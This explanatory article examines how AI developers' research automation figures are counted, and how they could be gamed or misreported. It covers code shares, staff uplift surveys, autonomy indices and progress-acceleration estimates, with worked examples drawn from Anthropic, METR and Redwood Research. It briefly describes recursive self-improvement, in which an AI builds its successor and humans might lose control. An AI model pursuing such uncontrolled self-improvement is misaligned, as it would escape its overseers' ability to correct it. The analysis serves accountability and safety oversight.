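# Gaming and strategic misreporting of AI research automation metrics

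## What research automation figures are and who relies on them

AI developers use their own AI systems to help build the next ones, and some publish numbers on how far this has gone. A research automation figure is any reported number for how much of a developer's AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, or how much AI speeds that work up. These figures attract interest because of where the trend could lead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a possible end point, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and warns that humans might lose control over such systems. A developer may gain from reporting a high figure, which can impress investors and recruits, or a low one, because a high level of automation can bring new safety duties.

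Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published several figures in 2026 that at first seem hard to reconcile. In June it reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 staff on its research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from using Claude Mythos Preview rather than no AI. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an automation index, a score based on rating many research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On that index, Claude led about 26% of the company's R&D work in August and did none of it fully autonomously, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).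 In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Research automation figures measure different things: lines of code, staff impressions, how autonomously AI does particular tasks, and how quickly finished models improve. AI's share of the work can therefore be given as 80%, 26% or zero, and the company's speedup as eightfold, fourfold or twofold, without contradiction.

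### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages. Researchers first come up with ideas, such as a new technique that might improve performance, and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Next they run the experiments, which for a large training run means spreading the job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Finally, they analyse the results, which often suggest new ideas.

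AI has automated some of these stages more than others. Coding agents made experiment design the most visibly automated part, while Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI monitors training runs. By June, Anthropic judged that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. A code share, the fraction of a developer's code attributed to AI under a stated counting rule, therefore measures only part of the pipeline and omits much of what determines whether the research succeeds.

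The stages of a process that have not sped up also cap its overall pace, a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this limit when its engineers had far more code to merge and found that human code review had become a new bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that AI could take over almost every task while one human activity, such as setting research direction, still holds progress back. Automating that last activity could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the automation figures.

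### Four families of figure

The published numbers fall into four families, according to what they count.

| Family | What the number counts | Anthropic example, 2026 | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity share | The part of some output or input that the developer attributes to AI | Over 80% of merged code | The counting rule; a flood of low-value output |
| Autonomy rating | How far AI works without people, task by task | 26% of R&D work led by Claude | The list of tasks; the strictness of the rater |
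| Uplift | How much more staff achieve with AI than without it | About 4x, by the median respondent | The wording of the question; who answers |
| Outcome | How fast the models themselves improve | About 2x the earlier pace | Computing power, staffing, the choice of earlier period |

Activity shares are the easiest figures to collect and perhaps the easiest to misread. In August 2026 a widely shared post claimed that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced the number to the share of merged code, which does not measure headcount. Autonomy ratings come closer to measuring what worries safety researchers, which is how much work AI does without a person steering it. These ratings require someone to judge each task, and Anthropic's index uses Claude for this.

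Uplift figures can come from surveys or experiments. Surveys are cheap, but Chan and colleagues warn that respondents may overrate AI tools while they are new and underrate them once they have become routine. Anthropic wrote that the true uplift in March was probably somewhat lower than its own 4x survey result, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the subtleties in the question. Experiments that compare teams with and without AI are more objective, but they need skilled participants and matched tasks, and the participants differ between trials.

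Outcome figures measure what research produces, regardless of who did the work. The main one is progress acceleration, the rate at which a developer's models improve now divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025 and that the plausible range for the acceleration is roughly 1.3x to 3x. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4x when models from other developers are included. Models can also improve faster for reasons other than AI assistance, so using an outcome figure to assess automation requires an estimate of AI's contribution. METR tentatively put that contribution at about 80% of the current acceleration.

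Another outcome measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a raw language model compresses text. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, following OpenAI. Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

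### What "four times as productive" can mean

The 4x survey result prompted Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to ask what the number was supposed to be a multiple of. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) he separates four notions:

- **Serial labour uplift** (his term is "serial labor acceleration"): if everyone at the company worked X times faster but had no AI, at what X would the company be exactly as productive as it is now?
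- **Parallel labour uplift**: if the company had X times as many people, with much the same skills and knowledge but no AI, at what X would it be as productive as it is now?
- **Current work acceleration**: if staff had to do last week's work again without AI, how many times longer would they need?
- **Fraction of work done by AI**: what share of the work, such as lines of code, came from AI?

A given multiple is worth most when it refers to serial speedup, because doubling everyone's speed shortens every step of a project, while doubling the staff does little for steps that must happen in order. Current work acceleration can overstate the value of AI's help because it counts work that no one would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to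 do the same. This measure would count that as four years saved, but Anthropic says the work would not have happened without Claude, so it may be worth far less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic's survey tried to avoid this problem by asking only about projects that respondents would have worked on regardless.

The fraction of work done by AI is the measure people most often mistake for a speed-up. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours. AI does nine hours' worth of that work, and the person spends three hours instructing the AI and checking its output. AI has done 90% of the original work, but the project still takes four hours of the person's time, so the speed-up is 2.5x, not 10x.

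Two other factors make the speed-up smaller than the share of AI-written code would imply. First, people produce more code when AI makes it easier. A reader's comment on the Redwood Research blog quotes Greenblatt's guess that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because people use AI to generate a lot of code of very low value. Second, some of the work isn't coding. In the discussion of a model by the researcher Thomas Kwa, one commenter argues that if non-coding work took half of everyone's time before AI, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of it, then even instant coding can at most double the output of code. An eightfold rise in merged code exceeds that limit, so either the non-coding work sped up too, or much of the new code needs less thought than the old code did.

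Another commenter on the Redwood Research blog goes further and calls current work acceleration and the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless, because both leave out how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. That seems right for estimating speed. But the fraction is still useful to a regulator who wants to know how much AI output needs human supervision, even when it includes low-value code.

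Greenblatt also gives a rough method for estimating progress from uplift. If *L* is serial labour uplift and *C* is the growth in computing power for experiments, research speeds up by about *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45. With *L* at 4 and *C* unchanged, that gives about 2.15. He attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which staff productivity does not speed up, so overall progress rises to 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75x. A survey answer of 4x therefore implies not far short of a doubling of progress. The exponents are uncertain. He thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are both somewhat plausible for labour, and across that range the same fourfold uplift gives overall progress of about 1.3x to 2.1x.

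Greenblatt did not believe the 4x figure. In April he guessed that the serial labour uplift was about 1.55x, which by his formula makes progress only about 20% faster. METR's November estimate is much higher. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it raises the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which by Greenblatt's formula would require a serial labour uplift of a little over 4x. The estimates may differ because AI assistance improved a lot between April and October, or because the formula is too conservative. METR's figure may also overstate the general pace, since it is based on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

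### A menu of fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues offer the fullest published list of metrics a developer could report. Their fourteen metrics cover the extent of automation, its effect on AI progress, and whether people can still oversee the process. They group the metrics by how a developer would collect the data. Five are experimental, such as tests of AI systems on research tasks. Two rely on staff surveys. Three are operational and draw on records of daily work, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI output proves defective. The other four are organisational and include researcher headcount and how computing power is split between uses.

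Chan and colleagues list metrics well beyond those developers usually publish, and several of the less familiar ones come from records that companies already keep. One is compute costs as a percentage of all R&D spending, which should rise as AI takes over work from salaried staff. Accountants can calculate it without asking anyone's opinion, but it also rises when a company pays for a bigger training run. Chan and colleagues say that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that the metrics are most useful in combination. They also concede that companies would collect most of the data themselves, that outsiders would find it hard to verify, and that a company could understate automation "for fear of government intervention".

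### Who uses the figures

Investors are one audience for these figures. Fortune (2026) reported the June code figures alongside the news that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public while urging an industry-wide pause. Potential recruits are another audience. Chan and colleagues expect companies to volunteer good results for recruiting and marketing, while weak ones may go unreported.

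Policy analysts and forecasters use the same figures. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, cited the figure for code per engineer to argue that progress toward recursive self-improvement was accelerating. Greenblatt wrote that a true 4x serial labour uplift would cut his median forecast for the arrival of a fully automated coder from four years to about 1.3. Governments have few other sources of information. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that outside knowledge of R&D automation depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

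Developers also use these figures, because their safety policies may tie precautions to the pace of progress. A company that underestimates that pace may put off safeguards it has promised to adopt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

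### From honest error to false statement

Readers cannot tell from a convenient number alone whether it was reported honestly. The possible explanations range from innocent to fraudulent, although readers may be quick to suspect dishonesty because so much depends on these numbers.

In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR called this a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence, but a mistake of this kind does not indicate intent to mislead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence.

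Selective presentation uses true numbers but leaves out others that would change the reader's view. One form is selective scoping, where a developer chooses which teams, models, tasks or dates a figure covers to raise or lower it. Every figure has a scope, so the choice of scope alone is little evidence of gaming. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share of the company's code at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only merged lines. Anthropic explained the difference in a footnote, which makes this an example of honest scoping.

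In reporting manipulation, the developer changes the reported number while the underlying work stays the same, for example by quietly starting to credit machine-generated files to AI. In real manipulation, the developer changes the work so that an accurate measurement gives the number it wants. It could have its agents write code that nobody needs, or add a perfunctory human approval to each task so that the task is rated as less autonomous. An auditor who checks only the arithmetic would miss real manipulation, because the arithmetic is correct. A false statement is a number that the person reporting it knows is false under the stated counting rule. To prove one, an investigator needs the underlying records and evidence of what that person knew.

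Real cases do not always fit one category. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would make "not yet" a fair summary of what it believed.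 The published wording cannot show whether Anthropic left out the uncertainty as a drafting choice or to avoid suggesting that a threshold had been reached.

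## Checking what a code figure counts

Readers need the counting rule to judge a code figure, but developers often publish the figure alone. Readers can work out most of the rule from the answers to five questions. The questions about people and dates matter only when the developer reports output per person or growth over time.

1. What is the unit? Developers can count characters, lines or merges. A merge adds a batch of changes to the shared codebase, usually after someone has proposed the batch as a "pull request" and someone else has reviewed it. Where agents submit bigger batches than people do, AI's share comes out higher in lines than in merges.
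2. Who counts as the author when a person edits AI output? The developer can credit the whole passage to AI, credit it all to the person, or divide it line by line. Record-keeping matters here too, since software that fails to tag some AI sessions leaves their lines on the human side.
3. Which repositories and file types are in? Research notebooks (documents that mix code with its results), scripts that run once, tests and machine-generated files may or may not be. The developer also has to choose between new code and everything already in the repository, where years of older human-written lines hold AI's share down.
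4. Who is in the denominator? A "person" may be an engineer, any researcher, or anyone who has submitted code in the past year. The developer may report the mean or the median.
5. What is the baseline period? A multiple of last year's output will be much smaller than a multiple of output before coding agents existed.

### One week under five rules

In a hypothetical week, a developer merges 100,000 lines of code. Agents wrote 60,000 of them, which nobody edited. Of those 60,000, 25,000 are tests and boilerplate, which is repetitive code that takes little thought. AI drafted another 20,000 lines, which people edited, and people wrote the remaining 20,000 themselves. Researchers also wrote 40,000 lines by hand in notebooks outside the repository.

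| Rule for AI's share | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafted the line, edited or not, among merged lines | (60,000 + 20,000) / 100,000 | 80% |
| AI wrote the line and nobody edited it, among merged lines | 60,000 / 100,000 | 60% |
| Unedited AI lines, leaving out the agents' tests and boilerplate | (60,000 − 25,000) / (100,000 − 25,000) | 47% |
| Unedited AI lines, with the notebooks added to the total | 60,000 / (100,000 + 40,000) | 43% |
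| Unedited AI lines, without the tests and boilerplate but with the notebooks | 35,000 / (75,000 + 40,000) | 30% |

The same week's work gives 80% or 30%, and the arithmetic is correct either way. Counting merges instead of lines would change the result again. Suppose the agents' lines arrived in 150 merges of 400 lines, the edited drafts in 100 merges of 200, and the human-written lines in 200 merges of 100. Under the most generous rule, AI then contributed to 250 of 450 merges, or 56%, compared with 80% of the lines.

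The 47% figure excludes the agents' tests but still counts any tests that people wrote or edited. If 10,000 of the people's lines were tests, excluding those too would give 35,000 / 65,000, or 54%. A developer that leaves out a type of file should leave it out of both the agents' and the people's line counts.

The best counting rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader worried about oversight should use the 60% figure, since it covers code that went in without a human edit, and should keep tests in the count, because a bad test can hide a fault elsewhere. A human may still have reviewed the unedited lines, so the reader should ask about that too. For a reader asking how much of the research AI does, leaving out the notebooks is a serious omission, because much of the experimental work happens there.

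Widening the scope can lower or raise the share. Adding the invented notebooks lowers it because they are all human work. At a company whose researchers use AI for throwaway scripts, adding experimental code would raise it, as it seems to have done at Anthropic.

### What the published figures count

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed he said it was true on many teams and "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines company-wide, and that only a minority of teams were near 90%. It put the share closer to 90% when counting all useful code, including scripts that run once.

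Amodei did not say which code his prediction counted, so Redwood Research had to write a counting rule to judge it. The rule covered the kind of code that employees write or might have written, probably as measured by what enters the relevant repositories. It excluded synthetic training data and the code that models produce during their own training. It included low-value code that people would not have bothered to write by hand, as long as they sometimes write code of that sort. Amodei qualified his claim in the same conversation, so it looks more like imprecise speech than a false statement, although Redwood Research faulted him for not clearly correcting the record.

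The published share of AI-written code fell while automation was rising, because the counting rule changed. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, put the AI-written share of the company's code at nearly 100%. Cherny counted his own output in pull requests. Four months later, Anthropic published its figure of more than 80%, counted in lines merged to production.

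Anthropic describes the 80% figure as conservative for two reasons. Its attribution software misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and the lines not credited to Claude include machine-generated files that no person typed. Suppose such files made up 10% of merged lines and Claude wrote 80%. Claude's share of the lines written by either Claude or a person would then be 80/90, or 89%.

The eightfold rise in output per person is less clearly defined. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, and its chart starts in 2021. Using 2021–2024 instead of 2024 makes little difference, because lines merged per engineer stayed flat over those four years. Including 2025 lowers the multiple slightly, because output had begun to climb. If 2025 averaged 1.6 times the earlier level, an equally weighted five-year average would be 1.12 times that level, and the eightfold rise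 would shrink to about sevenfold.

Anthropic also attributes the rise to "the typical engineer", but the number is a mean. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that it is total code divided by the number of contributors, not the median contributor's output. The gap between mean and median can be large. For example, ten engineers might each have written 100 lines a day. If nine now write 200 and the tenth runs agents that produce 6,200, mean output has risen eightfold, while the typical engineer's has doubled.

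In October 2026 Anthropic gave two higher figures in its filing to sell shares to the public, where securities law adds a penalty for misleading investors. It reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, and that the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the second figure from the amended version of the filing. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, a modification or a set of changes. Anthropic also did not state how much of the generated code reaches production without human retouching. The company warned investors that several of its operating metrics came from internal systems and had not been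 independently verified.

A rise from 8 to 45 means output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter. Output grew much more slowly in the earlier quarters of Kwa's account, from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The jump could be a real surge caused by more capable agents, or it could come from a change in the count. The June chart divides by "active contributors", meaning everyone who wrote any code in the previous twelve months, while the filing divides by engineers. If many occasional contributors are not engineers, dropping them from the denominator while keeping their code would raise the average. Anthropic could settle the question by restating the second-quarter figure under the filing's rule.

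Readers can also check whether a company's figure for AI's share of its code is consistent with its figure for growth in output. If output per engineer is *M* times the 2024 level and AI writes a share *s* of it, non-AI code per engineer is *M* × (1 − *s*) times the 2024 total. Claude's share was in the low single digits until early 2025, so humans wrote nearly all of the 2024 total. By the June figures, engineers produced at most 8 × 0.2, or 1.6, times as much non-Claude code each as in 2024. Machine-generated files and missing attributions could explain the increase.

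The filing's figures imply that each engineer writes at most 45 × 0.1, or 4.5, times as much code by hand as before. A 4.5-fold increase is unlikely, since engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. For human-written code per engineer to have stayed level, Claude's share by volume would have to be 1 − 1/45, or about 98%, which is consistent with "more than 90%". The figures would also be consistent if the share is measured in changes and the multiple in lines, which is a good reason to ask what counts as a contribution.

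Other companies publish less. TechSpot reports that Google put the share of its code written by AI at 75% in spring 2026, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in late 2025. Chan and colleagues describe the 50% as a share of new code, but that doesn't specify whether Google counts characters, lines or merges, or how it treats drafts that people edit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, estimated in April 2025 that AI had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. Taken literally, that figure includes code written over decades, so AI's share of Microsoft's new code at the time would have been much higher.

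| Figure | Period | Unit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged to production | All such lines, including machine-generated files |
| Anthropic, 8x | Second quarter of 2026 | Lines merged per contributor per day | 2024, or in one place 2021–2025 |
| Anthropic, over 90% | September 2026 | "Contributions", undefined | All contributions |
| Anthropic, over 45x | Third quarter of 2026 | Volume of code per engineer per day | Calendar year 2024 |
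| Google, 75% | Spring 2026 | Not specified | New code |
| Microsoft, 20–30% | April 2025 | Not specified | Code in its repositories |

Ranking the companies by these percentages would be a mistake. A trend within one company is more informative if the counting rule stayed the same, but even then equal increases in the share do not mean equal increases in output. AI writes one line for each human line at 50%, three at 75% and nine at 90%.

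### From eightfold code to researcher uplift

Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies for serial labour uplift, given that coding is only part of a researcher's job. The analysis is his own, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with it.

He starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs. Here the inputs are code and all the other work that goes into research, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

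research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

The exponent β means that a 1% rise in code raises research output by about β%, so each further line adds less than the last. Researchers get the most out of their hours by spending a fraction β of them on coding, however fast the coding goes. Kwa therefore estimates β from the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He uses one half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked.

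If AI multiplies the amount of code by eight and leaves other work unchanged, research output becomes (8 × code)^β × (other work)^(1−β). Dividing by the original output leaves an uplift of 8^β. When β is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

The result is sensitive to β, which Kwa sets to one half for simplicity while admitting substantial uncertainty. The same formula gives 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

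The uplift estimate is much less sensitive to how easily code can replace other work. Kwa tests this with a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which the parameter σ measures how easily one can replace the other. At low σ, code and other work are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other, while at high σ they are substitutes. If σ is 0.5, an eightfold rise in code implies that AI made coding 23 times faster and that researchers cut coding to 17% of their time, for an uplift of 2.75. If σ is 2, the same rise implies that coding became only 4.8 times faster and takes up 83% of their time, for an uplift of 2.91. The two uplifts are close because when the implied coding speed-up is larger, each extra unit of code is worth less, and these effects nearly cancel.

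They cancel so neatly only because 8 is close to *e*², about 7.39. The square-root rule is therefore a poor guide to the 45-fold figure in the filing. The Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of 6.7, but Kwa's CES equations give uplifts from 3.7 to 12.2 as σ rises from 0.5 to 2. At the low end, researchers would spend only about 4% of their time on code. Kwa rejects a similar share, 3.5%, as implausibly low, so the true range may be narrower, but it would still be wide.

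All of this assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Kwa partly drops that assumption in a version where AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

Verbose AI code lowers the estimate further. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The ten developers who had tasks of both kinds added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate, which he calls "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, and the square root of that is about 2.1. His version with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

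Verbosity may explain only part of the rise. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and Kwa's impression is that later models are not much wordier. If he is right, most of the increase from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline is real. He is not confident of this, because people who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat.

Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. People may also write more code because AI has made it fun, or pad their output because managers watch the count.

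Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's analysis, gives these problems more weight. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value. Dividing the eightfold figure by 1.5 and then by 2 gives 2.7, which Rush rounds to about 2.5 times as much real code. The square root of either number is about 1.6. Rush finds an uplift of two plausible. He objects to concluding so much from a single metric and questions which staff the eightfold figure covers. Much of the added code could come from staff who build products, whose gains would do little for research.

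Rush's discount may be too large. The Cobb-Douglas function already makes each extra line worth less than the last, so dividing by two for low-value code counts some of the same loss twice. Kwa also assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times faster, his 2.83 would become 3.22, and Rush's 1.6 would become 1.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with an uplift anywhere from about 1.6 to a little over 3, before allowing for uncertainty about β. The uplift could be above or below two, and by Greenblatt's formula, even an uplift of two would fall well short of doubling AI progress. Anthropic has data that could narrow the range. It could take samples of AI-written and human-written code, remove every line the programs don't need, and compare how much is left. It could also use time records to measure how much of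 the week researchers spend on code.

Kwa prefers code output, despite its faults, to a direct estimate of how much faster AI makes coding, because people shift their time towards tasks that have become worth doing. Output reflects that shift, unlike a per-task speed-up. This advantage holds only as long as people choose tasks for their research value.

### Choices that lower the number

A developer that wants a low figure can make the same choices in the other direction, usually without writing anything false. In the invented week, crediting edited drafts to people lowers the AI share from 80% to 60%. Leaving out the agents' tests and adding the notebooks lowers it to 30%. Poor records can also lower the figure. If attribution software misses a quarter of the lines that AI drafted, 80% becomes 60% with no change to the stated rule, and the developer has a reason not to fix the software.

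Multiples are just as easy to change, because they depend on the baseline. Anthropic's second-quarter output was 8 times its 2024 level, but only 3.2 times its level in the last quarter of 2025 and 1.4 times its first-quarter level. A developer could also lower the multiple by counting more people as contributors. If 1,000 regular contributors produce eight times as much as before, and the company lets 500 colleagues in sales and operations submit an occasional small change, the average per contributor drops to about 5.3 times the earlier level. Switching to the median could also lower the multiple. In the example of ten engineers, it would turn an eightfold rise into a twofold one.

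Converting code into uplift also leaves room for gaming, because the right verbosity factor is uncertain. An eightfold increase in code implies an uplift of about 2.6 with the lowest factor in METR's range, 1.22, and about 1.8 with the highest, 2.57. Both factors are defensible, so a company could choose whichever suited it and cite a real experiment in support.

Changing the counting rule between two reports is more suspicious than the original choice of rule, especially if the developer does not recalculate the older figure under the new rule. Even then, the change may have an innocent reason, such as better attribution software.

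Real manipulation could push the number even lower. Under the rule that credits AI only with lines nobody has edited, staff could make a trivial edit to every line before merging. In the invented week, that would cut the AI share from 60% to zero. But the edit history would look odd, with thousands of one-character changes seconds before each merge.

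## Checking how surveys and automation indices are scored

Unlike code figures, which start from a count, staff surveys and automation indices start from someone's judgement. The reader therefore needs to know who judged, what scale they used, and how the developer combined the answers into one number.

### How a survey produces a multiple

A developer asks staff how much more they get done with AI than without it, then picks one number to represent the answers. Suppose a developer asks twelve researchers and nine reply, with answers of 1.2x, 1.5x, 1.5x, 2x, 2x, 3x, 4x, 5x and 10x. The heaviest users of AI gave the four highest answers.

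| What the company reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Median of the nine answers | 2x |
| Mean of the nine answers | 3.4x |
| Median of all twelve, counting silence as no gain (1x) | 1.75x |
| Mean of the four heaviest users | 5.5x |

As with code per engineer, one extreme value pulls the mean above the median. An earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users had the same gap, with a median uplift of twofold and a mean of over threefold. Which average is better depends on how the researchers' work combines. If the nine researchers would be equally productive without AI and work independently, the mean gives the growth in their total output. But if a project needs the same amount of work from each of them in turn, slow steps count for more and the project speeds up by only 2.2x.

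People who don't answer a survey are hard to account for fairly, because they may have no use for AI or may be too busy running agents to reply. A company that drops them assumes they resemble the people who answered, while one that counts them as 1x assumes they gained nothing. Readers need the response rate to judge how much either assumption could affect the result.

Question wording also affects the result. If staff estimate time saved, an answer of 75% converts to an uplift of 4x, 80% to 5x and 90% to 10x, so small errors at the top of the scale cause large differences in uplift. As with code multiples, the baseline matters, so the question should specify whether staff are to compare their output with what they would produce with no AI or with last year's model.

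### What happens when someone times the work

METR's early 2025 trial, from which Kwa took his verbosity range, also tested whether experienced programmers could judge their own speedup. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

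A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but felt to the developers like 80. In a survey, they would have reported an uplift of 1.25x when the measured figure was 0.84x, an overstatement by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing later survey results by 1.5 would be a mistake, because the error may vary with the tools and the work. The trial is too small and too old to measure how current AI affects productivity, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

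METR ran a second experiment with newer tools and reported the results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Many developers also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed the work where AI helped most. METR thought the true speedup could be much higher. Timing the work avoids faulty self-assessment, but an AI company that wanted a low figure could still get one by letting staff choose which tasks to enter.

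### What the fourfold figure meant

Anthropic reported the fourfold uplift for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, a document describing the model's capabilities and risks. The company wrote that it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of the model. On the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt objected to the missing definition and also wanted to know how Anthropic had worded the question, how long people spent answering it, and whether the company's leaders believed the result. He suspected that well-informed staff would put serial labour uplift closer to his own low estimate than to 4x. The lack of detail mattered more than usual because Anthropic had not released the model, so outsiders had almost no other direct evidence.

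The system card also estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one observed. If the 4x figure means serial labour uplift, that would be about 40x. Under Greenblatt's formula, about 5.3x is enough to double progress, and 40x makes progress more than five times as fast, although he trusts the formula only for increases below about thirtyfold. For a 40x uplift to only double progress, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, below the 0.3 he treats as a plausible low value.

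Anthropic may have had a much more pessimistic model of how labour turns into progress, or its survey may have measured something looser than serial labour uplift. Greenblatt accepted that staff answers might mostly capture "vibes", in which case a survey result of 40x could be a sensible warning level, but he thought Anthropic should say so. Without a definition, a company could promote 4x as a productivity gain, then discount it when someone asks whether progress has doubled. This isn't evidence that Anthropic intended to do that. Anthropic later provided some of the missing detail in its June account of the March poll.

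Greenblatt would prefer to survey staff who understand the different kinds of uplift and have thought about forecasting, even if they don't represent the whole workforce. That would reduce confusion about the question but give whoever picks the respondents more influence over the answer. He also suggests having an outside body run the surveys, which would help with this problem, and that body could ask several companies the same questions.

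### A survey used to rule out a danger

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the company's research, so a low rating was convenient for the company. Sixteen people responded to the survey, which asked whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

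The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer and the result would have looked unanimous. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

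METR also thought the framing could lead staff to give lower answers. The survey's title named ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stricter safeguards, and its introduction said that staff's answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated the framing a minor issue and recommended more neutral wording.

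Five of the sixteen did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But checking only one kind of answer biases the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose four of sixteen people think a model meets the threshold, but two of them misread the question and answer no, while two of the other twelve misread it and answer yes. The mistakes cancel out, so there are still four yeses. If the company follows up only with people who said yes, it corrects just two of the four mistakes and reports two yeses instead of four.

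One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected to this miscount in its original review, but dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the summary. METR thought it would have been more accurate to say that one person did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. The follow-ups matter more than the missing answer, because they reduced the number of dissenters from five to zero, while the missing answer changes the count by only one.

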